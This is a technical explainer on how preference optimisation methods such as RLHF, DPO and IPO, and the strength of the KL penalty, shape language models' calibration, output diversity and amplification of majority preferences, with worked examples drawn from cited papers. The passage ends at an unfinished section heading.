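# How preference optimisation affects calibration and mode collapse in language models

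## What preference training changes in a language model

After a language model has learned to predict text, developers use preference optimisation to adjust it towards responses that people like better, or that another model rates higher on their behalf. This stage accounts for much of the difference between a program that continues a sentence and an assistant that answers a question. As side effects, the model often puts more confidence in its answers than their accuracy warrants, and its responses to the same prompt tend to resemble one another. Both effects concern the probabilities that the model gives to its possible responses.

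A language model works on text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt x and the tokens so far, it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, write the probability of a whole response y as the product of these:

π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | x, y₁) × π(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

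A three-token answer whose tokens have probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8 has probability 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.36. Over hundreds of tokens such products become tiny, so researchers add the logarithms of the token probabilities instead (the natural logarithm of 0.36 is −1.02). A model can assign a probability to every possible response this way, and training moves probability from some responses to others.

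Pretraining fits these probabilities to a large body of text. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then fits them to example responses that the developers picked. The loss function is the same, except that it counts only the tokens of the response, not those of the prompt. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, shows how much a pretrained model differs from an assistant. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the base version of Llama 3.1 405B names George W. Bush and then continues with text about executive orders, a gambling law and the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which went through the later training stages, answers in two sentences and stops.

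Pretraining and SFT both have the lowest loss when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the data. If a continuation follows in 30% of cases, the loss is lowest when the model gives it a probability of 30%. Matching the data is sometimes the wrong goal. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a misconception that half of all people believe. A good model should know of the misconception but shouldn't assert it in half of its answers about it. Preference training moves probability towards what raters like instead of matching the data.

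### From comparisons to a reward

Preference training uses preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt x, a preferred response y_w and a rejected response y_l (w and l stand for "winning" and "losing"). In the classic setup, the SFT model writes two responses to a prompt and a human rater picks the better one. These comparisons are often easier to collect than expert-written examples. Unlike SFT data, they also include an example of what to avoid. The rater judges each response as a whole, whereas SFT trains the model token by token.

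To turn comparisons into something a training algorithm can maximise, most methods assume the Bradley–Terry model. It supposes that every response has a hidden score, its reward r, and that raters' choices are a noisy reflection of the scores:

P(y preferred to y′) = σ(r(y) − r(y′)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The logistic function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If two responses have equal rewards, raters choose each one half the time. If the rewards differ by 1, raters choose the higher-reward response 73% of the time, and if they differ by 2, 88% of the time. Conversely, if raters choose one response 70% of the time, its reward must be higher by log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. These percentages depend only on the difference between rewards, so adding the same constant to all rewards for a prompt doesn't change them.

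A reward difference of 0.85 could come from raters who are all slightly undecided, or from a population in which seven people in ten firmly want one thing and three in ten firmly want another. The Bradley–Terry model gives both situations the same reward difference.

The older procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), trains a separate network, the reward model, to predict r from the pairs. It then lets the language model generate responses and adjusts it to earn more reward. Left to itself this would chase whatever the reward model happens to score highest, including text on which the reward model is simply mistaken. The standard objective therefore charges for movement:

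maximise E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here E is the average over responses that the model generates, and π_ref is the reference model, meaning the model before preference training (usually the SFT model). KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log π(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x) over the same responses. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities to responses and grows as those probabilities diverge. The coefficient β sets the strength of the KL penalty.

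Suppose only two responses are possible, the reference model gives each of them 50%, and the first has the higher reward by 0.85. Moving to a 90–10 split in favour of the first raises the average reward by 0.4 × 0.85 = 0.34 and produces a divergence of 0.37. The penalty for that divergence is 0.037 at β = 0.1, so the move is well worth making, but 0.37 at β = 1, slightly more than the gain in reward.

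Rafailov and colleagues say the penalty serves two purposes. It keeps the model near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and it preserves variety by preventing a collapse onto single high-reward answers, though this second effect is contested.

### How DPO does without a reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, starts from the fact that the objective above has an exact solution. For any reward r, the distribution that maximises it is

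π_opt(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities for prompt x add up to 1. Nobody can compute Z(x) in practice, because it is a sum over every possible response. But one can take logarithms and solve for the reward instead:

r(x, y) = β [log π_opt(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

The reward of a response is thus β times the increase in its log-probability from the reference model to the optimal model, plus a term that is the same for all responses to the prompt. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, so the shared term cancels. Apart from β, the remaining expression contains only probabilities from the two language models, which a developer can compute.

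The quantity at the centre of it is the log-ratio gap, written Δ. It measures how much more training has raised the log-probability of the preferred response than that of the rejected one:

Δ = [log π(y_w | x) − log π_ref(y_w | x)] − [log π(y_l | x) − log π_ref(y_l | x)]

The pairwise margin is βΔ. It plays the part of the reward difference in the Bradley–Terry formula, and the DPO loss for a pair is the negative logarithm of the probability which that formula gives to the rater's actual choice:

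L = −log σ(βΔ)

Training lowers the average of L over all pairs. It needs no separate reward model, and the language model does not have to generate text during training.

In one example pair, the reference model assigns log-probabilities of −40 to the preferred response and −38 to the rejected one. Before the first step, the trained model is identical to the reference, so Δ = 0 and the loss is log 2, about 0.69. After some training, the two values are −37 and −41. The preferred response has gained 3 and the rejected one has lost 3, so Δ = 6. With β = 0.1, the margin is 0.6, the implied probability of the rater's choice is 65% and the loss is 0.44. The pair also contributes less to the gradient, because its weight, σ(−βΔ), has dropped from 0.50 to 0.35. Pairs that the model still orders wrongly get more weight. When Rafailov and colleagues removed this weighting, the model could degenerate.

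Now suppose the two values had ended at −45 and −49. Both responses would be less likely than before, with the preferred one's value down by 5 and the rejected one's down by 11, but Δ would still be 6 and the loss 0.44. The DPO loss depends only on the gap within a pair, so it doesn't determine how likely the preferred response should be. Any probability the two responses lose together must go to responses outside the pair, for which the loss has no term.

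### Calibration, in two senses, and collapse

A model's answers are well calibrated when the probabilities it gives them match how often they are right. For example, four in five of the answers it gives 80% probability should be correct. The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy over groups of answers with similar confidence. A loss that rewards matching frequencies pushes a model towards calibration, but the preference objective has no such built-in tendency, because an answer's reward does not depend on whether the model's probability for it is well calibrated.

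A model can be perfectly calibrated without its probabilities being useful. If it gives 25% to each option of every four-option exam question, it is perfectly calibrated, because a quarter of those options are correct. But its probabilities don't help anyone choose an answer.

Preference calibration compares a model with people instead of with the truth. A model is preference-calibrated when the share of its outputs of each kind matches the share of people who prefer that kind. If 70% of users like short replies and 30% like long ones, such a model writes short replies about 70% of the time. There is a case for this on matters of taste or contested values, but not on factual questions such as the shape of the Earth. The example of the widespread misconception shows how the two senses of calibration can conflict.

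Mode collapse occurs when a model concentrates its output on one or a few responses even though many would be acceptable. It can occur even when the responses contain no errors and people agree about them. For example, a model that answers every request for a short poem with nearly the same good poem has collapsed, even if every reader likes the poem. Varied wording does not ensure good preference calibration, because a model can phrase the majority's opinion in many ways and never express the minority's.

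A model's outputs can collapse while its accuracy stays high. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) sampled sixteen answers per problem from versions of the open model Olmo 3. On grade-school mathematics, the finished reasoning version was right in 93% of attempts, against 56% for the base model, but the post-trained models' sixteen answers contained only about 1.3 distinct answers when compared by meaning. Losing diversity in exchange for accuracy may be reasonable for problems with a single correct result, but it is less so when the request is for a story.

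These distinctions matter in practice because many systems send answers above a confidence threshold straight to the user and the rest to a human reviewer. Suppose the answers above the threshold have an average confidence of 95%, but only 75% of them are right. One in four unreviewed answers is then wrong, when the operator had planned for one in twenty.

Repeated sampling helps only when a model's answers vary. Developers often draw many answers to a hard problem and keep one that passes a test, or take the most common result. If a model has a 30% chance of solving each problem on each independent try, ten tries solve 97% of problems. If it instead always solves the same 30% and fails the rest in the same way, its single-try accuracy is the same, but ten tries still solve only 30%. A majority vote does not help either, because the model repeats the same wrong answer to each problem it fails.

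Mode collapse also narrows the range of views a model expresses, so everyone who asks a collapsed model a contested question gets the same perspective. The narrowing can extend to people's own writing. Karouzos and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Padmakumar and He, which found that writing with a language model made the content of people's texts less diverse.

### Where DPO sits in a current pipeline

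Olmo 3 is a convenient case because the Allen Institute for AI released the data and checkpoint from every training stage. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that both the reasoning version (Think) and the direct-answer version (Instruct) were trained with SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning.

Their preference pairs differ from the textbook kind. For the Think version, a strong model, Qwen 3 with 32 billion parameters, writes the preferred response and a weak one from the same family, with 0.6 billion, writes the rejected response, so no rater compares them. The Instruct version adds pairs that GPT-4.1 judged. The model learned from the contrast between strong and weak responses. Further SFT on the strong model's responses lowered a development checkpoint's benchmark average from 70.3 to 64.5, while DPO on the same responses, paired with the weak ones, raised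 it to 72.9. Such pairs can improve reasoning, but they don't record what share of people prefer each response, so preference calibration can't be defined for them.

Ettinger and colleagues also use a slightly different loss, which divides each response's log-ratio by its length in tokens. They set β to 5, so the multiplier on the log-ratio is 5/50 = 0.1 for a response of 50 tokens, the same as in the example above, and 0.005 for one of 1,000 tokens. Values of β therefore can't be compared directly across variants of DPO, because a larger β doesn't always mean a stiffer penalty.

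In the last stage the model generates eight responses to each prompt, and training favours those that score above the group's average. The scores come from checks of mathematical answers, tests of code, checks that explicit instructions were followed and, for open-ended chat, a model acting as judge. Ettinger and colleagues dropped the KL penalty from this stage to allow freer updates, and they report no resulting over-optimisation or instability. These results do not show how dropping the penalty affects the variety of responses. The change is recent within the model family, since *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) gives a KL coefficient of 0.1 for a final reinforcement-learning run. In Olmo 3, then, only the DPO stage ties the model to a reference, and the model users receive has been trained further without one.

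The checkpoints also show that a narrower distribution does not necessarily mean a less capable model. After DPO, the Think model had lower entropy, meaning that its probabilities were less spread out. But it solved more problems than the SFT model on AIME, a mathematics competition for school students, when each had up to 32 attempts.

Other developers order the stages differently. Apertus 1.5, another open model, went through SFT, reinforcement learning, DPO and a final alignment stage, according to *Represented but misread* (2026). Lambert describes another pattern among large models of 2026, in which developers train several specialist models with extensive reinforcement learning and then combine their skills in one model by distillation. They train this model to match the specialists' probabilities on text it generates itself.

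## Setting the KL penalty: the distribution the objective aims at

For each prompt, a single distribution over responses maximises the KL-penalised objective. This target distribution depends only on the reference model, the rewards and β, so setting β helps determine where a perfectly successful training run would end. A better optimiser or more computing power brings the model closer to the target but does not change the target.

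The derivation of DPO started from this distribution, and the proof that it is optimal is short. Leave out the prompt x and write the objective as a sum over responses:

J(π) = Σ π(y) [r(y) − β log π(y) + β log π_ref(y)]

Since r(y) equals β log exp(r(y)/β), everything fits under one logarithm:

J(π) = −β Σ π(y) log [π(y) / (π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β))]

The product π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) doesn't sum to 1 over all responses. Dividing it by its sum, Z, turns it into a probability distribution, and the objective becomes

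J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π_opt), where π_opt(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

The term log Z does not depend on π. KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so J reaches its maximum only at π = π_opt.

In the earlier example of two responses with a reward difference of 0.85, the target at β = 1 is a 70–30 split. Moving from 50–50 to 70–30 raises the average reward by 0.17 and adds a KL penalty of 0.08. The 90–10 split overshoots the target.

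GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) conclude in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that following the gradient of this objective is equivalent to reducing the divergence from π_opt. If π_opt is concentrated on one response, correct training will therefore make the model lose its variety.

### How β turns a preference into a share of outputs

Z cancels when one response's probability is divided by another's:

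log [π_opt(y₁) / π_opt(y₂)] = log [π_ref(y₁) / π_ref(y₂)] + [r(y₁) − r(y₂)] / β

Under the Bradley–Terry model, if a share p of raters prefers y₁, the reward difference is log(p/(1−p)). Substituting that gives

target odds = reference odds × (p/(1−p))^(1/β)

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, state the same result as π_opt(y) ∝ π_ref(y) p^(1/β), where p is the share of raters who prefer y. They prove this by noting that the loss for training a reward model is lowest when the model's implied probability equals the raters' actual share, so a perfect reward model makes exp(r) proportional to p. Substituting this into the formula for π_opt raises p to the power 1/β. The result applies to both RLHF and DPO because they have the same optimum.

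Suppose 80% of raters prefer response A to response B, and the reference model finds the two equally likely. The raters' odds are 4 to 1. At β = 1 the target odds are also 4 to 1, and the model's outputs match the raters. At β = 0.5 the odds are 4² = 16 to 1, or about 94–6. At β = 0.1 they are 4¹⁰, roughly a million to one. Smaller majorities grow in the same way:

| β | A's share if 51% prefer it | A's share if 55% prefer it | A's share if 80% prefer it |
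|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50.5% | 52.5% | 67% |
| 1 | 51% | 55% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 52% | 60% | 94% |
| 0.1 | 60% | 88% | 99.9999% |
| 0.01 | 98% | practically 100% | practically 100% |

Slocum and colleagues say that developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1 for RLHF and DPO, which raises the raters' odds to a power between 10 and 100. GX-Chen and colleagues describe an even smaller value, 0.001, as common in reinforcement learning. At that value, a response that starts out as likely as another but scores just 0.1 higher ends up about 10⁴³ times as probable.

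The arithmetic is much the same with more than two responses. *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* (Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues, 2023) shows that if a rater's choices follow the Bradley–Terry rule, a reward model recovers the rater's preference distribution, and the DPO optimum is the reference distribution times the preference distribution raised to the power 1/β. The paper tests this by training a small model on simulated choices between single numbers, at β = 1, 4 and 16. The trained distribution followed the predicted curve, though all three values of β are far above the usual range.

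Slocum and colleagues imagine a survey on the best way to reduce income inequality, in which 55% choose a higher minimum wage, 20% education and job training, 15% a basic income and 10% lower taxes on the wealthy. If the reference model gives all four answers equal probability, the target distribution gives the minimum wage a probability of 81% at β = 0.5 and 99.996% at β = 0.1.

These figures depend on the units of the reward. Only the ratio r/β enters the target, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. The table assumes rewards on the Bradley–Terry scale, where a difference of 1.39 means an 80–20 preference. A trained reward model may exaggerate or understate such differences, and a program that awards 1 point for a correct answer doesn't use that scale. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, note that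 β can therefore correct for a badly fitted reward model. If overfitting had doubled every reward difference, β = 2 would cancel the error. By the same reasoning, β = 0.1 gives faithful shares only if the reward model's differences are ten times too small, and I know of no reason to expect that.

The formula can also be solved for β. If two responses have equal reference probabilities, β must be at least log 4 / log 19, or about 0.47, to keep an 80–20 preference from becoming more lopsided than 95–5.

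### What the reference model contributes

When two responses earn the same reward, the reward term in the odds formula is zero whatever β is, and only the reference odds remain. Suppose a problem has two equally correct solutions, and the reference model writes the first 90% of the time and the second 10%. The target keeps this 90–10 split whether β is 1 or 0.001. Weakening the penalty can make wrong answers less likely, but it doesn't change the ratio between the two correct solutions. Such ties are common when a program checks the answers, because every correct answer then usually gets the same score.

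GX-Chen and colleagues tested it on Qwen2.5-3B, a language model with 3 billion parameters. They asked the model for a random integer, either 1 or 2, and rewarded any valid answer with 1 point. Across several values of β and random seeds, all but one of the ordinary runs ended up producing a single answer, usually 1, which the model had favoured from the start. This is a stronger collapse than the formula predicts, because the target keeps the starting odds between the two answers. Unless those odds were already extreme, the training process itself must have removed the other answer.

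If two responses have different rewards, β determines whether the one with the higher reward or the one with the higher probability under the reference model is more likely after training. They are equally likely when β equals the reward difference divided by the difference in reference log-probability. In one of GX-Chen and colleagues' simulations, the response more likely under the reference model had a reward of 0.75 and a reference log-probability of −4.05, and the less likely one had 1.0 and −5.95. The switch should come at β = 0.25/1.90 ≈ 0.13, and the more likely response after training did change between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10.

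Xiao and colleagues show why β = 1 is not a safe choice either, even with a reward model that represents people's preferences perfectly. Let p_ref be the reference model's probability for A when only A and B are considered, and p the share of people who prefer A. At β = 1 the target probability for A is

p_ref × p / [p_ref × p + (1 − p_ref) × (1 − p)]

A's target share equals p only if p_ref is one half or everyone agrees. With p = 0.7, a reference model that favours A by 90–10 raises A's share to 95%, and one that favours B by 90–10 lowers it to 21%. As p_ref approaches 0 or 1, so does the target, whatever people prefer. Xiao and colleagues call this extreme case preference collapse and describe it as a loss of minority views, but the same arithmetic can also eliminate the majority's choice.

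They also prove that replacing KL with any other f-divergence leaves the factor p_ref in place. The replacement adds a distortion too, because the shares can then be wrong at β = 1 when the reference model is perfectly even.

To see how skewed real reference models are, Xiao and colleagues sampled pairs of responses from Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B and calculated each response's share of its pair's combined probability. Most shares were close to 0 or 1. They suspect that differences in length are the cause, since every additional token multiplies a response's probability by a number below 1. If the average token has a probability of 0.7, a response with 20 extra tokens is about 1,250 times less likely.

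Length makes this evidence weaker than it looks. There are vastly more long responses than short ones, so each long response can be very improbable even when long responses as a group are common. Comparing single responses can therefore be misleading. Dumoulin and colleagues trained a model only on sentences of 30 to 50 tokens, then used its probabilities to choose between short and long sentences. It picked the short sentence about 97% of the time, although it would hardly ever write one. Preference calibration concerns the total probability of each kind of response. Xiao and colleagues' proof applies to such totals if all the responses of a kind have the same reward, but their measurements don't show how skewed the totals are.

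### Reversing the direction of the penalty

The penalty used so far, KL(π ‖ π_ref), is the reverse KL divergence. Some researchers have proposed the forward divergence, KL(π_ref ‖ π), to keep outputs varied. The forward divergence averages over the reference model's outputs instead of the trained model's, and it becomes infinite if the trained model gives zero probability to anything the reference model can produce. Textbooks therefore call reverse KL "mode-seeking" and forward KL "mass-covering".

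GX-Chen and colleagues object that this description comes from fitting a distribution that is too simple for the data. If one fits a single bell curve to data with two humps, reverse KL settles on one hump and forward KL spreads the curve over both. A language model is flexible enough to reproduce both humps, in which case either divergence can reach zero and the contrast disappears. What matters then is the target, and for a forward penalty they derive

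π_fwd(y) = β π_ref(y) / (Λ − r(y))

where Λ is the number above the highest reward that makes the probabilities sum to 1. Responses with equal rewards have equal denominators, so they keep their reference odds here as well. The 90–10 bias survives.

For unequal rewards, the direction of the KL penalty matters. With an 80–20 preference, equal reference probabilities and β = 0.1, the forward formula gives about 96.5–3.5, while the reverse formula gives 99.9999–0.0001. At β = 0.01, the forward formula gives 99.6–0.4. Its minority response probability shrinks roughly in proportion to β, instead of exponentially in 1/β. This is an improvement, but the result is still far from 80–20.

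GX-Chen and colleagues also prove that the gradient of the forward-penalised objective is not the gradient of a forward KL divergence to any fixed target, so the textbook description doesn't apply to training. Minimising a true forward KL divergence to π_opt would mean supervised fine-tuning on samples from π_opt, which nobody can draw directly. Methods that fine-tune a model on its own highest-scoring responses approximate this.

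*The Choice of Divergence* (2026) takes the opposite view for training on checkable answers. It presents the habitual use of reverse KL as a neglected reason why models often solve fewer problems over many attempts even as their single-attempt accuracy improves, and proposes other f-divergences as a remedy. The two positions are partly compatible, because penalties with similar targets can differ in how strongly they penalise departures from them. In the 90–10 example, dropping the rarer solution adds only 0.105 to the reverse divergence. At β = 0.001, the resulting penalty is about 0.0001, too small to have much effect on a noisy training run. A forward penalty would grow without limit as the rarer solution's probability approached zero. GX-Chen and colleagues nevertheless found that neither direction alone kept outputs varied, and they preferred to change the rewards, using a method called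 MARA.

### Does the penalty cause collapse or prevent it?

Rafailov and colleagues credited the KL penalty with preserving variety, and an experiment supports this. In *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025) trained a very small transformer to write routes between points in a random network of 100 nodes, with a reward of 1 for any valid route. Without a penalty, the model reached 100% accuracy on its training pairs, and the variety of its routes kept falling afterwards. Eventually it wrote only one route for each pair of points, even over 100 samples, and its accuracy on new pairs declined. With a penalty, it kept producing many different routes, but its training accuracy stayed lower, and a stronger penalty lowered it further.

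Their theory explains how variety can disappear when all valid routes earn the same reward. Each update raises the probability of the routes the model sampled. Once every sample is correct, the updates have no direction on average, but chance fluctuations accumulate. A route that becomes rare is seldom sampled, so it is seldom reinforced. Wang and colleagues prove that the expected divergence from an even spread never decreases during this phase. Without a penalty, nothing counteracts this drift. The same drift, under a penalty too weak to stop it, may be why the models that GX-Chen and colleagues asked for a 1 or a 2 stopped producing one of the answers entirely.

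*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that if the reference model gives every response some probability, so does π_opt, since multiplying a positive number by an exponential can't produce zero. The paper concludes that the penalty prevents mode collapse, but this guarantee is very weak in practice. At β = 0.1, the 20% minority's response has a positive probability, but a user would need about a million samples to see it once.

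Much of the dispute comes from different baselines. Wang and colleagues compare a penalised model with an unpenalised one, and against that baseline the penalty helps. Xiao and colleagues point out that without a penalty, even a 51–49 preference sends all the probability to the response that 51% prefer. Slocum and colleagues compare the penalised model with the population's preferences, while GX-Chen and colleagues ask whether every good response is likely. A model trained at β = 0.1 can do better than one trained without a penalty and still fail the last two tests badly.

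The papers also disagree about what to blame. Slocum and colleagues attribute the loss of diversity to the KL term, whereas *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) locates the pressure in the maximisation of average reward, which the penalty merely opposes. Splitting the penalty into its two parts helps to sort this out:

−KL(π ‖ π_ref) = H(π) + Σ π(y) log π_ref(y)

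H is the entropy, and the other term is larger when the model writes text to which the reference model assigns high probability. Slocum and colleagues object that β controls both terms, so a developer who wants more varied outputs must also accept a stronger pull towards the reference model. Their method, soft preference learning, gives each term its own coefficient. The exaggeration of majorities seems better explained by the reward than by the penalty, because weakening the penalty makes the exaggeration worse. The penalty does, however, cause the skew that a model inherits from its reference model.

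### When amplifying the majority is a fault

Turning 80% into 99.9999% is harmful or useful depending on why the other 20% chose differently. If they misread the question or clicked carelessly, a model that matched the 80/20 split would give the worse answer one time in five.

Slocum and colleagues report that raters disagree 37% of the time in HH-RLHF, a widely used collection of comparisons for training helpful and harmless assistants, and they cite work that attributes much of this disagreement to random noise. (Xiao and colleagues attribute the 37% less clearly, to HH-RLHF and another dataset together.) If all of it is noise and every pair is equally hard to judge, a 37% disagreement rate means that each rater independently picks the better response about 75% of the time. A model trained on their choices would write the worse response about a quarter of the time at β = 1, but about once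 in 77,000 samples at β = 0.1. Slocum and colleagues liken the effect to a majority vote. This effect may help explain why a setting between proportional and standard training did better in their experiments than fully proportional outputs.

A majority vote removes only errors that raters make independently. Dumoulin and colleagues mention that human feedback tends to slightly favour longer responses. If that preference were 55–45 and unrelated to quality, training at β = 0.1 would turn it into 88–12.

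Some of the disagreement also appears to be real. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) mostly let its crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit, which leaves room for people to apply different standards. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), raters agreed 61.65% of the time when they gave one overall preference. When they judged helpfulness and safety separately, they agreed 69.00% of the time on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety. So part of the disagreement over the single question probably came from people weighing the two qualities differently, rather than from carelessness. But about a third of the judgements still conflicted after the split, and these figures can't show how much of that was noise.

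Where people really differ, amplification removes views, and pooling their choices can also teach a model to produce something none of them wants. Dumoulin and colleagues simulated two raters, one who likes iced coffee and one who likes hot coffee, and trained a model on their combined choices without recording who made each one. The model learned to serve lukewarm coffee. The rater who likes iced coffee prefers lukewarm to hot, and the rater who likes hot coffee prefers lukewarm to iced, so lukewarm does reasonably well in the pooled data. The researchers also pooled the choices of one simulated rater who liked short sentences and another who liked long ones, and the model trained on them wrote many sentences of medium length. When a single simulated rater liked both short and long sentences, the model learned to write both.

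Amplification can also hurt performance when nobody disagrees about values. Slocum and colleagues describe a hard geometry problem for which 60% of the preferred solutions use classical constructions and 40% use coordinates, but only coordinates work. If every attempt with coordinates succeeds, a model that keeps the 60–40 split solves the problem within ten tries 99% of the time. At β = 0.1, if the reference model gives both approaches equal probability, the split becomes 98–2 and the model solves the problem within ten tries only 16% of the time.

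Since β raises all the raters' odds to the same power, no setting of β can remove careless choices while leaving considered ones alone. Telling them apart takes information that a preference pair doesn't contain, such as who made each choice. Dumoulin and colleagues separated their two coffee drinkers without that information, but the same approach failed on the sentences.

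## Choosing the pairwise loss: when margins grow without limit

The target distribution depends on the share of raters who prefer each response, but most preference datasets don't record that share. Usually one rater or one judging model compares two responses once, and the dataset keeps only the winner. If 80% of people prefer A to B, a single rater has an 80% chance of choosing A and a 20% chance of choosing B. Either way, the observed preference for the winner is 100%, so DPO trained on such data can overshoot even its own target.

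To see why, suppose many raters judge the same pair and a share p of them prefer A. The average DPO loss on that pair is

L(Δ) = −p log σ(βΔ) − (1 − p) log σ(−βΔ)

The loss is lowest at the target distribution's gap, Δ = log(p/(1−p)) / β. At β = 0.1, an 80–20 preference gives a gap of 13.9 nats, a 99% preference gives 46, and a 99.9% preference gives 69. A nat is one unit of natural logarithm, so each additional nat multiplies the odds by 2.72. With a single label, p is 1 and the second term of the loss disappears. The remaining term keeps falling as Δ grows, so no finite Δ minimises the loss at any value of β.

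### The overfitting argument

Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, trace this to the way RLHF and DPO turn preferences into rewards. Their general objective maximises the average of Ψ(P(y preferred to y′)), minus β times the KL divergence from the reference model. Here y comes from the model being trained, y′ comes from whatever process supplied the comparison responses, and Ψ is any non-decreasing function. If raters follow the Bradley–Terry model, choosing Ψ(q) = log(q/(1−q)) gives the same optimum as RLHF and DPO.

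The reward difference between two responses is the log-odds that one beats the other, which has no upper limit. Raising a response's chance of winning from 98% to 99% adds about 0.7 to the difference, as much as raising it from 50% to 67%. At 100% the difference is infinite, so the losing response gets a probability of zero however large the KL penalty's weight β is.

Small samples can make a preference look unanimous when it isn't. Three raters drawn from a population split 80–20 will all agree 52% of the time, and a single rater's label is always unanimous. Azar and colleagues argue that this affects RLHF less because its reward model tends to underfit. The regularised reward model passes finite reward differences to the second stage. DPO has no separate reward model, so it loses that protection.

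The argument applies most directly to a model that can adjust the gap for each pair independently, but a language model shares its parameters among all pairs. If it can't tell a thousand similar pairs apart, and 80% of their labels favour the shorter response, the best common gap is still 13.9 nats. This averaging breaks down as the model memorises individual pairs, which is easier when it sees them repeatedly.

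Azar and colleagues tested the argument on toy problems with a few responses and no prompt. In one, the data contained a single label for each pair of three responses: a beat b, b beat c and a beat c. The reference model gave each response a probability of one third, but after 18,000 training steps DPO had put nearly all the probability on a at every β they tried.

Two of their other illustrations are less convincing. They say that DPO removes any response that never wins a comparison, which follows from the loss. But their example dataset has only two comparisons, both between a and b, with one win each, so the DPO loss has no gradient for c. In another example, one of four responses beats each of the others 75% of the time. They report that at β = 0.1 DPO instead picks a response that beats one rival 99% of the time but wins only 25% of the time against each of the other two. By their own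 formula, with responses sampled evenly, the first response has the higher average log-odds, 0.82 against 0.60.

No real run reaches an infinite gap. With β = 0.1, the weight of a pair in the DPO gradient, σ(−βΔ), falls from 0.5 at the start of training to 0.2 when the gap Δ reaches 13.9 nats and 0.01 when it reaches 46 nats. Under plain gradient descent, the gap eventually grows with the logarithm of training time, so each doubling of training time adds about log 2 / β, or 6.9 nats.

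In a run of fixed length, β still affects how far the model moves. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, trained a translation model with 7 billion parameters on pairs with a clear winner. On new pairs of the same kind, the average margin βΔ was 8.2 at β = 0.1, 9.5 at β = 0.5 and 10.0 at β = 1. Because the margins were similar, the average gap Δ shrank from 82 nats to 19 and then 10 as β increased. A margin of 8.2 corresponds to a modelled preference of 99.97%.

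### A finite target: IPO

The remedy that Azar and colleagues propose, identity preference optimisation (IPO), sets Ψ(q) = q. The reward of a response is then its average win rate against the sampled responses, which can't exceed 1. At the optimum, the log-ratio gap between two responses is

Δ = (win rate of y − win rate of y′) / β

In the 80–20 example, suppose A and B are sampled equally often. Half of A's comparisons are with itself, which counts as a 50% chance of winning, and half are with B, where its chance is 80%. A's win rate is therefore 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.65, and B's is 0.35. At β = 0.1 the gap is 0.3/0.1 = 3 nats.

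A developer doesn't have to estimate these win rates, because a squared loss on individual labels has the same optimum when the data cover all the responses:

L_IPO = (Δ − 1/(2β))²

For a single label at β = 0.1, the loss is lowest at a gap of 5 nats. If 80% of the labels on a pair favour A, those labels pull the gap towards +5 and the rest pull it towards −5, so the average target is 3 nats.

The table compares the two methods at β = 0.1, for two responses that are equally likely under the reference model and sampled equally often:

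| Share of labels favouring A | DPO gap | A's share after DPO | IPO gap | A's share after IPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 2.0 | 88% | 0.5 | 62% |
| 80% | 13.9 | 99.9999% | 3.0 | 95% |
| 99% | 46 | practically 100% | 4.9 | 99.3% |
| 100% (for example, one label) | no limit | 100% | 5.0 | 99.3% |

IPO limits the damage from a single label, but its output probabilities still don't match the raters' preferences. For example, it can turn an 80–20 preference into 95–5. With an even reference and two responses, β = 0.25 comes close to preference calibration for narrow majorities. At that setting, 55% stays at 55%, 80% becomes 77% and 99% becomes 88%. In the experiment with three responses, the IPO formula gives 45%, 32% and 23% at β = 1, but about 96%, 3% and 0.1% at β = 0.1. A weak penalty therefore still allows near-collapse, but under IPO β controls how close the model gets to collapse.

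*Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) criticises IPO for using the same target margin, βΔ = 1/2, for every pair, which would correspond to a 62% preference under the Bradley–Terry formula. IPO therefore pushes pairs with a weaker true preference too far apart and pairs with a stronger one not far enough. A single label doesn't show how strong the preference is, so doing better requires an outside estimate of its strength.

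The finite target can also leave the preferred response less likely than the rejected one. IPO adds its 5 nats to the reference model's log-ratio, as *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) points out. If the preferred response is 20 tokens longer and each extra token has a probability of 0.7, its log-probability starts about 7.1 nats below that of the rejected response. When IPO reaches its target exactly, a gap of about 2.1 nats remains.

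### What each loss does to a pair already in order

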